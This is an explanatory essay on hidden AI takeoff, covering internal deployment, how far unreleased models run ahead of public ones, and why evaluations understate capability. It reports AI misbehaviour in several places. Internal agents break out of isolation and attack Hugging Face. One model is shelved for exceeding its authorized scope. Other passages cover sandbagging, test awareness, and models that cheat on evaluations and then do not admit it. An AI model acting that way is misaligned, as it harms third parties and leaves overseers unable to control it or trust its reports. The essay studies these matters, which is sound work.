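# Hidden AI Takeoff and the Lag in Public and Government Awareness of AI Capability

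## What a hidden takeoff is, and from whom it is hidden

In writing about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff is hidden from a group if, while it happens, that group cannot see how fast AI is advancing or what level it has reached. The group matters because a legislature, a rival company and a foreign intelligence service may know quite different things about the same laboratory at the same time.

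Nobody has shown that a takeoff has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start a takeoff, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Some of them work at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. They also warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside the company seeing it.

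The idea took its present form in 2025. In April, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a long report on the subject by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, and contributors to online forums argued over "secret intelligence explosions" in the same year.

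### From training run to public release

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, which is made of simple connected units, and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and run tests between rounds until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, content filters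 and the "scaffolding" that lets it plan and use tools. Finally, they deploy it inside the company or to customers, then monitor and update it.

In practice, internal use starts before this sequence is over. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) quotes Anthropic as saying that staff were already using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more of them as time went on. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it. Pistillo also points out that a company may keep a system internal for the system's whole life.

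Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that definition because it leaves out models that the public can also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data. They would define internal deployment by the task a model does, and call models available only inside the company "unreleased".

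The dispute over "internal deployment" matters because the two meanings involve hiding different things. Outsiders cannot measure the ability of a model used only inside the organization that built it. They can measure the ability of a public model without knowing how much it speeds up the company's research on its successor, so a hidden takeoff could run on a model that anyone can rent. The term most often refers only to the first case, in which the level of capability is hidden.

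Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because a company's choices about its internal systems determine which products the public gets later, and when.

### Intelligence explosion and time horizon

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1966. A takeoff could in principle have other causes, such as a rapid increase in computing hardware, but people in the field seldom distinguish the two terms. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in much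 the same way.

The kind of takeoff most relevant to secrecy is driven by software alone, because it needs no new chip factories and a company can use each improved system almost immediately to help develop the next. If AI systems do all of a company's research, each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Economists of AI compare these two effects using r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

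Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Much depends on that "if". The estimates rest on limited historical data. A training run can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and experiments need computing power that better software does not supply. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this last point mixed. The tenfold figure illustrates what "explosion" would mean, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

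Time horizon is the most common measure of progress towards that point. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the 50% horizon on its software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These figures cover only the models METR has been able to test, so the longest horizon of any existing model is at least as long as the longest published one.

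### Observers and their lags

Five observers matter here, and they learn in different ways.

A takeoff can be hidden even from the developer, because a company may not know everything its own systems can do. Stix and colleagues expect developers' tests to miss some abilities, which the developers will discover only by using the system in their daily work. Knowledge also spreads unevenly inside a company. In the AI Futures Project essay's scenario, a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the newest system can do, while most employees do not.

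The developer's own government contains many observers. A president may have a briefing that a legislature lacks, and a testing institute may have examined a model that the responsible regulator has never heard of. Rivals and their governments are a third group of observers, who can learn about a developer's work through hiring, hacking and espionage. Kokotajlo's example is the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Outside researchers (academics and independent testers) can examine only the systems they can access, and the public mostly sees released products.

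The word "internal" is therefore misleading on its own. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for their own use. But by "internal" the researchers generally meant withheld from public or commercial release, not necessarily from government agencies. A takeoff of that kind would be visible to some officials but not to the public.

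The awareness lag puts a number on the difference. For a capability that first exists at date t₀, and an observer X who comes to know of it at date t(X), the lag is

L(X) = t(X) − t₀.

The lag was at least six months for someone who first heard of GPT-4 on its release day, and close to zero for the staff who had been using it. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement. How far ahead unreleased models actually are is an empirical question.

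The lag can be measured only after the observer finds out, so any list of known lags leaves out capabilities that are still hidden, and an average taken from it will probably be too short. The amount of progress a lag hides also depends on the pace of progress. A six-month lag hides six months of progress at today's pace, but at the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it would hide what now takes five years. Secrecy that does little harm today could therefore matter a great deal during a takeoff, even if nobody became more secretive.

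The lag also differs from the internal-public gap, which is the distance, in months or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. A company can shorten the public's lag without narrowing the gap by announcing a model it doesn't release, because the public then knows about the model but can't use it.

### Knowing, believing and acting

An observer who "doesn't know" about a capability may lack any of four things, the simplest being knowledge that the capability exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, warns that without visibility into development, a company could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

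An observer may know that a model exists without knowing how capable it is, and test scores are of limited help. The same paper notes that it is hard to turn a benchmark result into a level of risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world.

A takeoff can also stay hidden from people who have the relevant information but don't believe it. According to Anthropic, its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. That figure is public, but a reader who takes it for marketing remains, for practical purposes, unaware of what it describes. Disbelief can be reasonable, since the company measured its own work and gains from looking advanced. Among the researchers whom Field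 and colleagues interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen more evidence for it, or they may have had a stronger motive to believe in it, and the interviews cannot establish which.

Last, an observer may know about a capability, believe it is real and still not act, sometimes through neglect and sometimes because the evidence seems too thin to justify action. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

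These four do not have to happen in order. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models without knowing how capable the models were, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Strictly, the awareness lag ends when an observer learns that the capability exists, but a government may then need another year to assess the system, believe the assessment and pass a law.

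### Why a capability stays out of sight

A capability can be hidden by secrecy, withholding or latency, and each has a different remedy. Under secrecy, the people who know of a capability choose not to tell others, so the remedy is disclosure. Withholding is milder because the developer acknowledges the model, but the public cannot use it and so cannot check the developer's claims. Outside access does much to fix this. A latent capability is something a model could do with better prompting, tools or further training but has not yet been shown to do, so there may be nobody who knows of it. The only way to find it is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Even then, as Stix and colleagues note, a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed it.

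Real cases mix these causes. In 2026, Anthropic did something close to announcing a model and publishing its scores while letting only a few partners use it. Charnock and colleagues record that, before any release of Claude Mythos Preview, the company published detailed benchmark results and reported a significant leap in cyber capabilities, and that its staff had already used the model widely during the later stages of development. Outsiders therefore faced secrecy until the announcement and withholding afterwards. The public knew that the model existed and how capable it was by Anthropic's measurements. Partners with access could test those claims, while academics without access had to decide how far to trust them. The company also put the average productivity gain among its staff at fourfold, which is much more relevant to takeoff than any benchmark score but much harder for outsiders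 to check.

A proof from a model that nobody outside the company can use can be excellent evidence, but only of a narrow ability. In July 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. Any competent mathematician can check the solutions without trusting OpenAI, which leaves little room to doubt the mathematics. But a correct proof does not reveal how many attempts failed, what each one cost, how much people helped, or what the model can do outside mathematics. The same proof could come from a model that finds it once in a thousand tries or one that finds it every time. The public learns only the minimum the model can do, because the company withholds the model and keeps some of its methods secret.

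A model can also be released before anyone has found its best use. The internal-public gap is then zero, because everyone has access to the model, but every observer's awareness, including the developer's, still lags behind what the model can do. This case is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, so the ability people can draw from a model may keep rising long after pre-training ends. The case is not by itself a hidden takeoff, because an ability that nobody uses does not speed up research. It would become one if the developer found the use first, applied it to its own research and kept it secret, even though anyone could rent the model.

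The remaining possibility is that AI systems use an ability before any person knows of it. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's August 2026 "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report", the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it. For about a week, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, and Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI linked it to them.

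## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Developers seldom publish the date a model first worked, so outsiders have to estimate the gap between that date and public release from scattered dates. Seven models have enough known dates to compare. In the table, "company" marks a developer's own statement, "press" a news report or article, "outside group" a record kept by independent researchers, and "inference" a date worked out from the others.

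| Model | Existed by | Announced | Public release | Gap the dates support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 (inference) | March 2023 (company) | 14 March 2023 (outside group) | About 6 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024 (inference) | 20 December 2024 (outside group) | 16 April 2025 (outside group) | At least 117 days |
| OpenAI's Math Olympiad model | July 2025 (company) | July 2025 (company) | Still months away on 28 August 2025 (press) | Months |
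| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (outside group) | By early May 2026 (company) | A few partners only (company) | Perhaps 5 to 6 months (inference) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 (inference) | By 7 August 2026 (company) | From 3 September 2026, in stages (company) | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 (press) | No launch | Shelved (press) | Open-ended |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 (company) | September 2026 (company) | None by 24 November 2026 (press) | At least 7 weeks |

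GPT-4's starting date comes from counting back six months from its release. The wait for o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, is easier to date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists o3's publication on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. The full gap was longer than those 117 days, because OpenAI had the model for some time before announcing it. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, o3 scores about 147, and the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI released during the wait, scores about 142.

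A new flagship product may still lag behind its developer's best unreleased model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, after extensive internal testing, while the model that had earned a gold-medal score in July was still months from release. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI therefore already had a model that was better at mathematics.

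OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after warning that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the then-unreleased model (Reuters, "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", August 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organizations, with paying users to follow over the coming days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, so the release closed the gap for most uses of Astra but not for hacking.

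OpenAI should know the true starting date, at least for Astra. Its safety documentation describes a "blocking alignment evaluation" before internal use, so staff cannot start using the model until it has passed a check on whether it behaves as intended. The day a model passes is a natural date to count from, and publishing it would replace the 27-day minimum with a measured figure.

GPT-6.1 Astra is in the table only because of a press report. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its testers had authorized. When a company shelves a model and nobody tells a newspaper, there are no public dates to record, so any list like this one is missing an unknown number of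 such cases.

OpenAI has publicized its mathematics model without releasing it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model on 6 October. Seven weeks later, the public still could not use the model.

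### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only a few partners use it, which made the gap between its released and unreleased models public. METR tested an early version in March 2026. Anthropic probably withheld the model from everyone else mainly because of its hacking ability, since a tool that finds security holes for defenders also finds them for attackers.

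METR's measurement gives a rough estimate of the gap in spring 2026. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR put the withheld model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been publicly available since February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The withheld model's horizon was therefore at least 1.3 times as long. The exact ratio is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

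OpenAI claimed on 3 September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). If that is true and covers Mythos Preview, the gap closed within five to six months of METR's test, when paying customers got a better model. However, OpenAI is a competitor and made the claim on Astra's launch day. Another public model may also have caught up sooner. In hacking, where Mythos Preview stood out, OpenAI held back Astra's full ability as well.

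### Estimates of the gap

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is for the delay before an announcement, which can come well before a release. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 together, so both delays were six months, the middle of his range. The two delays have since diverged. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result within days or weeks but held the model back for much longer. In such cases, three to nine months is too long for the awareness lag and possibly too short for the gap between internal and public models.

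Acharya and Delaney wrote in AI Frontiers that the models behind the major products spend "months" inside the company before release, though they gave no single figure. They said the gap between unreleased and released models could widen as models become useful for AI research, because a company gains little by selling competitors access to its best research tool. They thought some important systems might never be released.

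The contrary view is that the public already has access to nearly the best models that exist. An internal model may excel at one task, such as competition mathematics, but perform poorly on others, because much of the work that makes a model pleasant and reliable comes late in post-training. It may also cost too much to run for millions of people. On this view, a company's staff would often choose the released product over the stronger prototype for everyday work, and the gap in useful ability is much smaller than the Olympiad result suggests.

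Release dates give this view some support. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days. If OpenAI had held each model for six months, it would have had four or more finished generations waiting for release at once, which seems unlikely for a company competing for customers. A gap of weeks to a few months is more plausible for ordinary product updates. But a company could release updates often and still wait much longer to release a new base model, the network produced by pre-training, from which it can build several products.

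OpenAI published evidence on exactly that point in November 2026. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist released its internal measurements of how well successive base models predict text they have not seen. The unit is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

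log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

A lower log loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

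OpenAI's chart extends past GPT-6.2 Astra to a model labelled only as internal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and "a further gap to the next internal model". Such direct comparisons of released and unreleased systems are rare, but this one uses a scale with serious faults. The scale covers only pre-training, and Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although post-training made the later model far more capable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI has a better base model than the public does, but it cannot be converted into months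 of lead or into tasks that the internal model can do.

### What insiders told Axios

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported a much larger gap. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills wrote that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources said that the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. The sources did not claim that any internal model had surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

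One debate is about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some people want to go further and stop training new ones. One idea is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. The gap between internal and public models would then be permanent, and outsiders would have to judge the strongest models from those products.

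OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed one recent model's pre-training to allow for more security. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that the gap is large.

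Two dozen anonymous sources make it very likely that the debate is real and that many insiders believe the gap to be wide. But they are not two dozen independent measurements of the gap, since a single impressive demonstration could have persuaded them all. A source "familiar with the internal debates" might work with the model every day or might only have heard about it in a meeting. Frightened people are also more likely to call a reporter. "Far more powerful" could mean a lead of three months or a year, and the report gives no test score that would help to choose between them.

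Public examples give only a little evidence of how far unreleased models run ahead. Mills cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician's announcement did not specify which version he used, so the claim that the model was unreleased rests on Axios.

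### The same lag at a faster pace

Suppose that the gap stays fixed at L months while the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months. If the best public model has a horizon of H₀ · 2^(t/d) at time t, the best internal model already has the horizon that the public will get L months later, H₀ · 2^((t+L)/d). Dividing the second by the first gives the capability factor:

factor = 2^(L/d)

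The starting horizon and the date cancel, which leaves only the lag and the doubling time. The table applies the formula to the two ends and the middle of Kokotajlo's range. The seven-month and 89-day doubling times come from METR's data. The four-month figure is close to the 4.2 months that "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found for METR's 80% horizon. The one-month doubling time is hypothetical.

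| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 512 |

If a company always releases its models six months late, its lead over the public grows from 1.8 times to 64 times when the doubling time for task length falls from seven months to one. If the public model succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time, the internal model would succeed equally often at 29-hour tasks with a seven-month doubling time, and at tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, with a one-month doubling time.

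But the factor measures task length, and a model with four times the time horizon is not four times as useful. Going from one-minute to four-minute tasks changes little in a research lab, while going from one-week to four-week tasks might change who does the research. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear test of success, and most jobs are messier. The 50% success threshold also limits how useful the model is, since someone has to check the work of a model that fails half the time.

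Measurements of the same model can differ by as much as the gap between internal and released models. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported METR's estimate for GPT-5 as around two hours. Five months later, METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" put the same model at 214 minutes, because METR had changed its set of tasks. That revision is about as large as the growth expected over the six-month gap if time horizons double every seven months. The formula also rests on the assumption that the internal model is a preview of the next public one, which is a bad description of a system that a company has specialized for mathematics.

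A further problem, and the most important one for a hidden takeoff, is that outsiders calculate the doubling time from models they can test. With a six-month gap, they are measuring how fast the company was moving six months ago. If the internal doubling time has since fallen from four months to one, an outsider would still put the lead at 2.8 times, when it could be as high as 64 times. Free Press Journal reports that, according to a footnote in Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's loss curve (its log-perplexity over time) accelerated steeply in 2026, which hints at such a change. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, but it also acknowledges that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

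## Capability that nobody has yet drawn out

Even full access to a company's internal models would not be enough to determine how capable they are. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped it too early or left out a tool it needed.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities: prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, using software to guide it through many steps, having testers pick the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI calls the work part science and part craft, and says methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

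An early estimate of how much such techniques add came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They worked out how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is what an unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions of fact and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain was above 20. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training run. But Davidson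 and colleagues took their figures from other papers instead of running their own experiments. Those papers were often the ones that introduced the techniques, so the figures probably favour the tasks where each technique works best.

### Prompts, tools and memory

Some of the 2023 gains needed only a better prompt. Adding a few solved examples improved performance on one language benchmark as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would have. Asking the model to think step by step matched the effect of more than nine times the training compute on many benchmarks, though each answer took about ten times as much compute to generate. Developers now train models to reason this way by default, so weak prompting probably hides less capability than it did then.

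A model can still score far below its ability when it loses its memory of earlier steps. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness, the software that feeds a model information, runs its tools and controls what it remembers. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves as well, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier play instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

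In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI built for the purpose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

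| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter, which is still a very large difference. With reasoning effort set to "none", it did better in the adapter than at any effort level in the Standard harness. It was also cheaper to run in the adapter at every effort level.

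Both scores are valid. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness supplies everything a player needs and treats all companies' models equally, so 62.7% is a fair measure of how well Astra manages with its own notes. The adapter score is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff can achieve with the model at work. OpenAI was already using both memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so in this case the benchmark's readers were further behind the model's capability than OpenAI's customers were.

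A change of harness can also exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

The effect also appears outside puzzle games. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared harnesses for finding security holes, all running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same ten tasks. With one harness, the model solved all ten for $8.58. With two others, which cut off old history, it solved five with each, for $49.34 and $21.06. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the comparison cannot isolate memory as the cause.

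### Computing power per task

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, to keep costs down and results comparable. Until late 2025 the caps seldom mattered much, because models got stuck long before they ran out. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher cap cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so these abilities had stayed hidden mostly because testers were used to spending little on each run.

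Measured ability depends heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks at roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A low cap reduces measured ability most on the longest tasks, because they need more tokens. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

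McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds outside hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budget. Models could resubmit answers up to 999 times, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was right. Scores on software, mathematics and expert knowledge rose with the budget, and newer models usually gained more. On medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

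Larger budgets do not always raise scores, however. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that much larger budgets barely improved one model's score on a hacking benchmark. Testers have to raise the budget cap to find out whether a model would score higher.

Low token caps may mislead people watching for a takeoff most by making progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. There is also no obvious budget at which to stop. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens.

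### Fine-tuning, combined models and easy tests

A model may fail a test because it was trained to refuse. OpenAI therefore measures dangerous abilities on versions that almost never refuse, according to a passage of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Fine-tuning can also sharpen a skill that the general model has only in rough form. A tester who uses only prompts can miss both the abilities hidden by refusals and the skills that fine-tuning would improve.

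A group of models may do better than any one of them alone. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of this sort in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*, which says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. On average, the best single model for each benchmark answered 82.4% of questions correctly. A perfect selector that sent each question to the most suitable model would have reached 88.8%. A perfect judge that picked out a correct answer whenever there was one among the 210 attempts at a question would have reached 95.2%.

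The 82% is the fall in error rate from the best single model to that last arrangement, averaged across benchmarks. Performance rose by 12.8 percentage points. The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the paper's table lists an average cost of about 17 cents for the single model and $9.34 for the combination, 55 times as much.

The perfect judge does most of the work. If model l answers a question correctly with probability π(l), and each of the 21 models makes k attempts, the chance that at least one answer is correct is

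1 − ∏ (1 − π(l))^k

If each of 21 models had only a 1% chance of solving a problem and made ten attempts, the combination would score 88%, because it gets credit when any of the 210 attempts is right. These gains are partly real where an easy and reliable check exists, as with code that must pass a set of tests. Most work has no such check, and picking out the right answer among 210 is the hard part.

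An easy test can also hide ability, because better elicitation cannot raise a score that is already near 100%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect success rates on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon. Two models that both score near 100% may differ greatly in ability, and a developer testing an internal model will not see the difference until someone writes harder tasks.

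### Models that underperform on purpose

In the cases so far, testers failed to draw out what a model could do. A model could also perform below its ability because training has left it with a tendency to hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. Such underperformance is "deliberate" here in the sense that the model has the ability and its own processing keeps it from showing, whatever else is or isn't going on inside it.

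*The Elicitation Game* studied hidden abilities using "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The testers made some of the models harder to unlock with a technique called circuit-breaking, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, many methods worked, and combining them worked better. On programming tasks with the hardened models, only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded. This shows that a model can have an ability that prompting does not reveal. The study does not show how often this happens in commercial models that nobody trained to hide abilities.

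Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to infer that it is being tested. It lowers a measured score only if the model then behaves differently, for instance because training has rewarded it for looking harmless to evaluators.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains how strongly failed tests suggest that a model lacks an ability. In the simplest version of its argument, a test draws out the ability with probability q per attempt if the model has it, and never if it doesn't. A model with the ability then fails all n attempts with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 30%, such a model would fail ten times in a row only 3% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence that the ability is absent. If q is 1%, it would do so 90% of the time, so ten failures show almost nothing. To estimate q, testers need a positive control, another model that certainly has the ability.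 But if the model under test recognises the test and the control does not, the testers will overestimate q and trust the failures too much.

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task, so a measured score is a lower bound on its ability, provided it didn't cheat on the tests it passed. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they admitted it less than half the time. Cheating can push a score above the model's real ability, so testers have to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. Such checks may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people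 oversee AI systems are weakening.

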